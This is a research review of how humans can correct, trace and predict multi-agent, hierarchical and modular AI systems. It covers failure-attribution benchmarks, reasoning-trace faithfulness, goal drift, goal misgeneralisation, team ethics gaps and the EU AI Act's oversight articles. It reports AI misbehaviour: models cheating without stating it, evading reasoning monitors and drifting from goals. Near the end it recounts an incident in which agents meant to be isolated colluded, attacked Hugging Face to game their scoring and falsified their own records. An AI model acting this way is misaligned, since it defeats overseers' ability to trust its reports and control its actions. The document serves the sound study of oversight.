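These results concern bias in learning, which is only part of the problem of accepting correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, summed over time, can make an agent meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every environment in a class where the agent can also tamper with its own reward. Even a learner with the right update rule therefore needs a stop mechanism that it cannot reach.

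### Conditions for each intervention

| Intervention | Multi-agent system | Hierarchical controller | Modular agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | The orchestrator can redirect running workers. Without an orchestrator, every agent receives and confirms the change. | The upper level takes the goal as an input, and training covered similar goals. Otherwise, someone has to retrain it. | The agent rereads its goal record and replans, and the new goal survives any summaries. |
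| Forbid an action | Every agent's harness enforces the rule, and no subagent gains permissions that its parent lacks. | Engineers know what each skill does and no remaining skill includes the action, or a shield with a sound model stays on. | Code outside the model checks every tool call. |
| Require approval | Each request reaches someone who can answer it, and shared limits count all the agents' actions together. | The choice is slow enough and clear enough to judge, and the machine can wait safely. | The harness holds the exact action until it receives an answer, and treats no answer as a refusal. |
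| Stop the run | A complete list of running agents exists, the signal reaches them all, and someone deals with half-finished work. | The machine has a safe way to stop. If it is still learning, its update rule does not teach it to avoid interruption. | The harness can end the loop and running commands without the model's cooperation, and someone can reverse the effects that matter. |

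## Can a failure be traced to the part that caused it?

Suppose the courier left on time, but the box contained item D instead of item B. The shift manager wants to know which part of the system to fix. The records of a multi-agent run might show these steps:

1. The orchestrator asks the stock agent where B is.
2. The stock agent relies on an outdated record and answers "shelf 14", which now holds D.
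3. A cart takes the item from shelf 14 and puts it in the box.
4. The checker, whose job is to compare the labels with the order, approves the box.
5. The orchestrator has the box sealed.

The stock agent and the checker both made mistakes. Researchers disagree about which of them an investigator should name.

### Which mistake counts?

The usual target is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark around this idea. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i)}$ be the run that would have followed if step $i$ had been correct. For a failed run, the decisive error is at step

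$$i^* = \min\{i : Z(\tau^{(i)}) = 0\}.$$

Correcting step 4 would have saved the warehouse order, because the checker would have rejected the box. Correcting step 2 would also have saved it, and step 2 came earlier, so the stock agent is responsible under this rule.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They trace a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. They consider a run recoverable as long as some later part has the job of catching the mistake. If that part misses it, they attribute the failure to that part. By this rule, the checker at step 4 caused the failure.

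Both answers are useful, since the manager should probably update the stock records and improve the checker. But under TraceElephant's rule, adding a checker changes which part is at fault for the same mistake. Without a checker, the stock agent would be at fault. This makes it hard to compare how often each kind of part fails in systems with and without checkers.

"Inevitable" also needs some interpretation. A language model's output varies, so the orchestrator might look in the box again at step 5, and strictly speaking the failure isn't inevitable until the courier leaves. In practice, the people who label the runs have to judge what each part was supposed to do.

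Some runs have no decisive error. If the system had also forgotten item C, correcting the location of B would still have left the order incomplete. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, a team had to find the missing character in a program written in the obscure programming language Unlambda. A browsing worker returned incomplete definitions, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and an assistant made up an answer. DCFA estimated that correcting either earlier mistake would not fully fix the result, so it selected the assistant's step. An engineer who repaired only that step would leave the browsing fault in place.

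### Can a language model find the culprit?

Developers often take several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose a failed run by hand, according to *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore want language models to do it. To test them, Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 language-model systems, in which experts labelled the agent and step responsible for the failure. In 126 of the runs, called "generated", an algorithm had assembled a team for the task. The other 58, called "hand-crafted", come from Magentic-One, a team designed by people. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

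A random guess is right surprisingly often in the generated runs because most of them are short. They average about 9 steps, while the hand-crafted runs range from 5 to 130.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, the best published method on the full benchmark. EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, such as when the wrong box is sealed, and works backwards through the information that each step used. In that example, the approval depended on the contents of the box, which depended on "shelf 14", which came from the stock agent. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It then selects up to four possible causes from these two searches, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

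In the long, hand-crafted runs, EMFA's accuracy depends mostly on the backward search. Without it, EMFA identified the right step in only 1.7% of runs, which is worse than guessing. Without the search for loops, it still identified the right step in 31.0%. The loop search mattered more in the generated runs, where removing it reduced step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

These results come from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse using the same method. Their step accuracies were 25% to 29% on hand-crafted runs and about 40% on generated ones. The reason is unclear, but may be that the researchers developed their prompts with GPT-4o.

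In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted much stronger models directly, without any special method. The table compares three of these models with EMFA and CHIEF, the previous best method.

| Investigator | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
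| GPT-4o, whole log in one prompt | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, about half the runs | 67.9% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about half the runs | 78.6% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, about half the runs | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. EMFA named the correct step in only two more of the 58 hand-crafted runs than CHIEF did. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report correspond to 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated runs, so a single hand-crafted run changes a score by 3.6 points.

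A recent model with a simple prompt now does about as well as an elaborate method built on a 2024 model. It does much better than GPT-5, which reached only 13.8% and 27.8% when Wang and colleagues had it examine the runs step by step. The best methods still miss the step that caused the failure in about half the short runs and more than 60% of the long ones.

Some higher figures come from easier conditions. DCFA reaches 53.2% on the generated runs with DeepSeek-R1, but it also receives the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have. ASCon, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the purpose, identifies the right step 63.3% of the time on a different set of runs. Those runs are probably easier for trained models, since StepFinder, another trained model, scores 52.7% on them but does much worse on Who&When.

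A tool can also be useful if it narrows the search to a few steps. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, report that the step their small model ranks first is the faulty one in 29.6% of generated runs and 23.0% of hand-crafted ones, and that the faulty step is in the top three in about 60% and 30%. A person who checked three steps would therefore find the error in most of the generated runs, which are shorter. StepFinder takes less than a second per generated run, while DCFA takes about five minutes for a run of either kind.

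### Recording what each agent saw

Who&When contains what the agents produced, but generally not what they received. In the warehouse, such a log would contain the stock agent's answer, "shelf 14", but not the record it had read, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the record was wrong or the agent had misread it. Chen and colleagues examined all 184 runs and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

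TraceElephant fills this gap. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each system and its language model to store every request and reply, along with the tool calls it could observe. They also recorded each system's configuration. Of 380 runs, the 220 that failed became the benchmark. To investigate the failures, they used an agent running on GPT-4o that could move through the trace and open individual steps.

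| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| All three | 66% | 30% |

The inputs help more than the configuration, but having both helps most. Inputs show what an agent knew, and the configuration specifies what it was supposed to do with it. In these tests the investigator also had the correct answer or the results of software tests. Without this information, step accuracy with the full trace fell from 30% to 26%.

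Experts disagree about these cases too. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The three TraceElephant annotators initially had an alpha of 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed. Some of the investigator's "wrong" answers may therefore be defensible, although expert disagreement probably can't account for most of a 70% error rate.

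### Is one agent easier to diagnose than a team?

TraceElephant includes failures from SWE-agent, the single-agent coding system, and from Magentic-One and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task. For SWE-agent, the investigator has to name a functional part, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent. The investigator named the right step in 29.6% of SWE-agent's failures, 30.8% of Magentic-One's and 30.6% of Captain-Agent's. It named the responsible part in 63.6% of SWE-agent's failures and the responsible agent in about 67% of the teams' failures.

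This is evidence against Reid and colleagues' view that attribution for a single agent is mostly a matter of keeping records. The comparison is imperfect because SWE-agent repaired software while the two teams answered general questions, and only 44 of the failures were SWE-agent's. But having one decision loop did not visibly make the single agent's failures easier to trace. The agent's trace still contains a long series of choices in which an early mistake can look reasonable.

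When an error happens can affect how easily it is traced more than the number of agents does. In Magentic-One, the investigator found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a false assumption may not become visible until later work fails. By then, Magentic-One may have replanned several times, and the trace contains many faults that are more obvious.

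Magentic-One's failures are concentrated in the early steps, where the investigator is least accurate. SWE-agent's failures also tend to start early, but the investigator's accuracy stayed fairly steady throughout those runs. Early mistakes therefore do not necessarily lead to late detection.

StepFinder compensates for this by giving earlier steps a slightly higher score. Without this adjustment, its accuracy falls by about three percentage points on both parts of Who&When. The adjustment should help with systems that usually fail early, but it could mislead an investigator when the real mistake comes near the end.

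### Rerunning a suspected step

Calling a step decisive is a claim about what would have happened if the step had been correct. The direct test is to correct the step and rerun the system from there, but the methods above rarely do this. EMFA instead uses a language model to predict the result. Liao and colleagues point out that this matches how Who&When's labels were made, since those also rest on expert judgement.

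TraceElephant comes with the software needed to replay each run, which Chen and colleagues used to test up to three suspected steps per failure. At each one, they changed the request so that the agent would avoid the mistake, then observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They didn't continue the replays to the end because they had found that many failures come from faults in a system's design, which correcting one step may not fix. The replays can therefore show that a correction improves the next three steps, but not that the run would succeed.

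A complete test also needs several reruns, because a language-model system may succeed the second time by luck. Suppose engineers rerun the warehouse system ten times from step 2 without changing anything, and it packs the right item three times. They then correct the stock agent's answer and rerun it ten more times, and it succeeds nine times. The correction appears to raise the success rate by 60 percentage points, which is much better evidence than a single successful rerun.

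Testing one suspected part this way takes 20 runs. It also requires a simulator or another safe copy of the environment, because running the tests for real would mean sending out 20 couriers to investigate one bad order.

### What the three kinds of trace contain

The same wrong box would leave different evidence in each of the three families.

| | Multi-agent system | Hierarchical controller | Modular agent |
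|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Each agent's instructions, inputs, messages, tool calls and results | Observations, chosen skills or subgoals, their start and end times, estimated values, and low-level actions | The goal and any changes to it, memory entries, plans, tool calls, results and the checker's verdicts |
| Useful clue to the wrong item | The stock agent's answer beside the record it read | "Fetch B" ended with the robot holding D | The memory entry "B is on shelf 14", with its source and date |
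| What may remain unknown | Why a model misread its input, or what another agent left out of a message | Why the networks preferred this skill or these movements | Whether the planner's stated reason influenced its plan |

A hierarchical controller's trace can often show which level went wrong. Suppose a robot should have fetched B but ended up holding D. If the upper level chose "fetch B", the lower level failed to carry out the skill. If the upper level chose "fetch D", the lower level carried out the skill correctly and the mistake was made above it.

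Tracing a failure to the part that caused it is easy only when the skills have names that match what they do. A decoded subgoal, such as one of Director's images, can help in the same way. A picture of the robot holding D would suggest that the upper level had set the wrong item as the target.

Neither a name nor a picture explains why the upper level made its choice. The log may show a higher estimated value for "fetch D" than for "fetch B" because the two items look alike to the camera, or because D appeared in far more of the training orders. The log would be identical in both cases.

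Engineers can investigate further by changing the input. If the controller's networks are fixed and the engineers have stored the random numbers it used, it will make the same choice again from the same observation. They could then replace D's label in the camera image, change nothing else, and see whether the controller chooses B. If it does, that would show that the original choice depended on the label. The test wouldn't explain how training produced that dependence, but it might be enough to fix the fault.

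A controller that continues to learn needs more careful records because its options can change. The log should identify which version of the networks was running. Engineers who train with a method such as HIRO, which replaces subgoals in its stored experience, should also keep the original subgoals.

Who&When and TraceElephant contain only language-model systems, and the trained investigators described above were also tested on runs from such systems. This work includes no comparable score for hierarchical controllers, so we can't tell from it whether they are easier or harder to diagnose than language-model systems. A test for them might be simpler to build, because researchers could use a simulator to plant a fault in one level, record the failed run, then remove the fault to confirm that it was the cause.

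### Are an agent's stated reasons evidence?

The traces of language-model agents often include written reasoning, but a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision. These traces may therefore be less informative than they look next to a controller's numbers. The checker might have written, "The label matches item B, so I approve the box," which would be a useful explanation only if it described what led to the approval.

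In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows why an investigator shouldn't rule out a cause just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

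Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks too hard to complete without writing out the steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing unless they received substantial help. By this standard, a long calculation of delivery times is fairly good evidence of how an agent chose a courier. A checker's one-sentence reason for approving a box is much weaker evidence, because the model could easily have made the decision without writing it.

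Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for writing about its intention to cheat could teach the model to cheat without writing about it. Developers who want to use reasoning as evidence therefore have good reason not to train models to make their reasoning look acceptable.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap in models that diagnose failures. They trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from the internal activations of a small Qwen model. On the generated runs of Who&When, the classifier was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own written answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Part of this difference may arise because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not.

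The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the network that attended to the faulty step and the parts that produced the answer. This raised the accuracy of the Qwen model's written answers to 30.2%. The model had evidently processed useful information that was missing from its written answers, so a model's text can be an incomplete guide to the information inside it. The result doesn't show how often a large agent's account of its own reasons is wrong, because these were small models used as investigators.

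An investigator can still use a stated reason as a hypothesis and compare it with the agent's inputs. If the checker received a clear photo of D's label, it misread the label, and the manager may need a better checker. If it received no photo, its claim to have matched the label can't be true, and the manager should connect a camera. The checker's written reason would be the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues therefore consider a record of each model call's inputs more important than whether the transcript includes its reasoning.

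## How far can each system's behaviour be predicted?

Once the shift manager has fixed the cause of the wrong box, she has to decide whether to leave the system alone with tomorrow's orders. That depends on three predictions:

- *Will it succeed?* She might know, for example, that it packs 95 of every 100 orders correctly.
- *What will it do next?* If the robot is about to turn into aisle 3, nobody should leave a ladder there.
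- *What will it do in conditions unlike its tests?* The warehouse may rearrange its shelves or start selling a product that the system has never handled.

We can sometimes predict whether a system will succeed but not what it will do, or the reverse. A strong chess program will almost certainly beat an amateur, although the amateur can't predict its moves. Anyone can predict the route of a robot that always drives to shelf 14 for item B, but the robot will fail whenever B is somewhere else. An average score, such as those Kim and colleagues tried to predict for each design, is only a partial guide to success because it doesn't show which orders will go wrong.

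### Does the same task give the same result twice?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 language models five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026.

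If an agent succeeds in a share $p_i$ of its runs on task $i$, its outcome consistency over $n$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_n - 1)^2}{n}.$$

Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of runs. One always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, so its consistency is 1. The other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. The consistent agent is much easier to work with, because a manager can find the two tasks it fails and give them to someone else.

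Outcome consistency was low for every model. The researchers had turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it, so some of the variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences on the companies' servers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability.

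Rabanser and colleagues compared the actions agents took in repeated runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. For example, an agent might look up the stock and then check the map in one run, but check the map first in the next. Often this is harmless, as in the plan for fetching C from its locked cage, which had 20 valid orders. But it matters if the agent sometimes charges the customer before it checks the stock. The variation also makes it harder for an auditor to write down what a normal run looks like.

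The researchers also asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and measured the calibration and discrimination of the answers. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. *Discrimination* is the chance that a successful task received a higher rating than a failed one. An agent that rates every order at 70%, and gets 70% of them right, is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the manager choose which boxes to open.

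Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents rated their confidence after finishing, so the ratings can help someone decide whether to check a result, but they don't show whether an agent can tell in advance that it will fail.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can also affect the result. Many models were sensitive to such changes, although most performed well when tools failed or data was rearranged. A manager who tests the system with one wording may therefore get a different success rate with another.

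Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, so their results can't show which of the three families is most consistent. One advantage of a trained controller is that engineers can replay its choices exactly in a simulator. In a real warehouse, though, the camera image is never the same twice, and the controller's designers may not know which small differences will change its choice.

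### Can we predict an agent from its stated goal?

People can also predict a modular agent's next action by reading its goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that this makes such agents considerably safer than controllers trained by reward. Their "language agents" store goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and the surrounding program makes the language model use those sentences whenever it plans. The agent therefore behaves as though it had beliefs and desires, which people have spent their lives using to predict what others will do.

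The main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with language-model agents in 2023. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent that day asking neighbours for votes. Anyone who had read his goal could have roughly predicted this without knowing anything about the network that produced his plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that stated goals also help in unfamiliar conditions. An agent told that its goal is to open chests, and that keys are useful only for this, should stop collecting keys once it has enough. Its designers can also tell it to look for objects of a certain shape rather than a certain colour, even if every object it has encountered so far had both.

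The language model inside an agent may not act on the agent's stored goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that has developed its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them. They find this unlikely for two reasons. First, nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Second, its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to keep any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

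The claim that the model has no indication that it is controlling an agent is no longer true of most systems, because its prompt lists the tools it can call and developers train models specifically to act as agents. The point about memory is stronger, but it holds only if the records are accurate and somebody reads them.

An agent can also depart from its goal without any secret scheme. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of such "goal drift", all the agents tended to drift further from their instructions when tasks were long and required them to adapt, or when other goals competed for their attention. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated its main experiment with newer models. An agent manages a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news press it to cut emissions instead. The measure of drift at step $t$ is

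$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in shares that suit the stated goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in shares that don't. An agent with its whole budget invested, 80% of it in profitable shares, has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 steps, every model newer than GPT-4o-mini showed zero or very close to zero drift, which supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, in which it drifted, and gave its history to a newer model with the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure before, generally drifted further. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the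 right goal.

The stated goal was the same in both tests, so nobody could have predicted the difference without also reading the history. This could easily matter outside the laboratory, because an agent's memory is such a history, and a company that upgrades the model partway through a long job gives the new model the old one's record.

In a further test, the researchers changed the instructions after 15 steps from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, and so did Qwen3-235B. Editing a goal record may therefore fail to change the goal an agent pursues, even when the agent rereads the record.

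Some of this drift probably came from misunderstanding the goal. GPT-5-mini had struggled to follow the goal after taking over, but did so consistently once the researchers spelled out that it also covered shares the fund already held. The results come from ten runs per test with models from 2025 or earlier, and an inherited history had quite a different effect in a second environment, a simulated emergency room. These results are good evidence that a stated goal can fail to predict a system's behaviour, but they don't show how often this happens in current products.

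### Skilled at the wrong thing

A controller trained by reward has no record of its goal to read, so its designers have to infer the goal from its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed how this can go wrong using CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on many levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

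They then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Its reward had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*: in new conditions, the agent keeps its skill but pursues a different target from the intended one. It differs from ordinary incompetence, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders about. Langosco and colleagues express the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. If $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability that something pursuing a goal would take this path, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ the probability that an unoptimised policy would, goal misgeneralisation means a low reward with

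$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading directly to the goal's former location was goal-directed. For a path that got stuck after the starting point moved, the probability was 0.07. The method is hard to use on larger problems because it needs a list of possible goals and a lot of computation.

It can be hard to predict which wrong target an agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape, although the reward had never distinguished the two. A third agent earned reward for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect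 keys it did not need. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to avoid this mistake.

More varied training greatly improved the results, even when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them throughout the level. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where the target was a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Designers also have to work out which features to vary, and they may not know that a feature matters until the agent has followed it.

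Ordinary tests can easily miss that a system has learned the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) distinguishes levels where the intended goal and the substitute lead to the same place from levels where they lead to different places. In two of its mazes, all the trained agents did well when the goals coincided, including those that went to the wrong place when they didn't. A warehouse robot could likewise pass every test on the old shelf layout despite having learned the wrong target.

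### Does a hierarchy contain the problem?

None of these experiments used a hierarchical controller, so what follows is inference from how such controllers learn.

Suppose item B was always in aisle 2 during training. The upper level could learn to choose "drive to aisle 2" whenever an order includes B. After the shelves move, the lower level will carry out that choice perfectly and the robot will arrive in the wrong aisle. The mistake is no less serious for being confined to the upper level, because a lower level trained under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even when the subgoal is wrong.

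The lower level can have a similar problem. If B always came in a blue box during training, the skill engineers call "fetch B" may be "fetch the blue box". The robot can then bring back the wrong item even when the upper level makes the right choice. If both levels learned from the same training runs, both mistakes could be present at once.

One of Langosco and colleagues' results suggests that two trained parts of an agent can learn different wrong targets from the same experience. Their CoinRun agent had an *actor*, which chose its moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level, the critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, where the coin had always been. The actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times. An actor and a critic are not two levels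 of a hierarchy, but the result is a reason to test each level's target separately.

Named skills make such tests easier. Engineers can put B in a red box and run "fetch B" many times on its own, without filling whole orders. Options discovered during training have no stated target to test against.

Improving one level may also make a mistake at the other level worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with a learned model of the world. If the part that scores outcomes is biased, making that model more accurate lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. By the same reasoning, if the robot is sent to the wrong aisle, better driving skills would get it there more reliably.

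Skills can also fail in a new layout, whatever their target. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) tested this by freezing a set of learned skills and training a new upper level to use them. With OPAL, an earlier method for learning skills from recordings, the controller did well in a maze when the recordings showed purposeful movement, but failed completely when they came from low-quality exploration. With HILP, another method, near-perfect recordings led to weaker results in new layouts, while recordings of less skilled behaviour that covered more ground helped. Predicting how a skill will transfer therefore requires knowing both the method and the data used to learn it.

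### Why isn't it enough to test each agent alone?

Suppose every cart in the warehouse follows the rule "wait until the aisle is clear". A cart tested alone always finds the aisle clear and never fails. When two carts meet head-on, each waits for the other and neither moves. Both are following the rule correctly, so testing a single cart cannot reveal the fault.

An agent's behaviour in a group is hard to predict from tests of that agent alone, because much of its input comes from the other agents. The tests don't include those inputs, so joining a group puts the agent in conditions it wasn't tested in. Testing every combination of situations quickly becomes impractical. If each of five agents can be in ten relevant situations, testing them separately takes 50 tests, while testing them together takes $10^5$, or 100,000.

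*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The carts are an example of miscoordination, since they share a goal and still get in each other's way. One of the report's collusion case studies covers pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. A pricing program might look competitive when tested against fixed prices, but two such programs could learn that neither gains from undercutting the other. The report also lists seven factors that make group failures more likely, including the structure of the network connecting the agents and the possibility that a group will act as though it had goals of its own.

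Syed and colleagues also state that interacting agents can behave in ways that can't be predicted from their individual properties, but they don't measure this. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to a single Claude model and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten tasks involved advising a business, such as planning how to raise a regional bank's profits, and the researchers based them on cases in which US regulators had punished companies. The other two involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories attracted more views than true ones. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

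With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the researchers defined for the business proposals as following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, gave the single agents' proposals an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teams' proposals 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this accounted for only about 22% of the gap in a language model's ethics scores.

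The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all, while a single agent was given the whole problem. Second, when some agents in the consultancy raised concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without looking for conflicts with their own work.

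A newer model changed the results, but not in the same way for every task:

| Task | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Claude Opus 4.1 | The same, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business advice | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The news result is the most useful for prediction. Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation than Opus 4.1, both alone and in teams. The improvement was the same size in both cases, so the gap between single agents and teams did not change. Tests of single agents would have correctly predicted that teams would improve, but would not have revealed the gap.

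There was no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-5-mini's teams barely worked because it often failed to send emails in the right format. The experiment shows that the same model can behave quite differently in a group, and that the size of the difference depends on the model and the task. It doesn't show that teams are generally less ethical than single agents, because the results varied between models and the tasks were designed to set profit against ethics.

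Shen and colleagues also found that a team's results varied from run to run partly because its agents communicated in different patterns. A team therefore has a source of variation that a single agent lacks, in addition to the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

Developers can also be wrong about whether their agents are working as a group. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact with each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for the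 work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

The agents attacked Hugging Face, although their assigned tasks did not include doing so. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Together, the agents reached milestones that they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gain information for the others.

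A forecast that wrongly assumed the agents were isolated would have missed this. Developers therefore need to test whether agents are isolated before relying on tests of single agents.

The incident also weakens the argument that a language agent can't hide a plan because its memory is readable. METR reconstructed much of what had happened from the agents' written record, but only afterwards. The record was so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of their own record, although every falsification it saw was small.

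## What do rules on human oversight require, and can each design meet them?

METR reconstructed the Hugging Face attack after it happened. The European Union's 2024 AI Act will require companies to build some AI systems so that people can follow and stop them while they run. Article 12 covers traceability, and Article 14 control.

### What Articles 12 and 14 require

Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risky situations and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Other articles generally require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

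Article 14 covers human oversight while the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
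- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which in the wording reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal must bring it "to a halt in a safe state".

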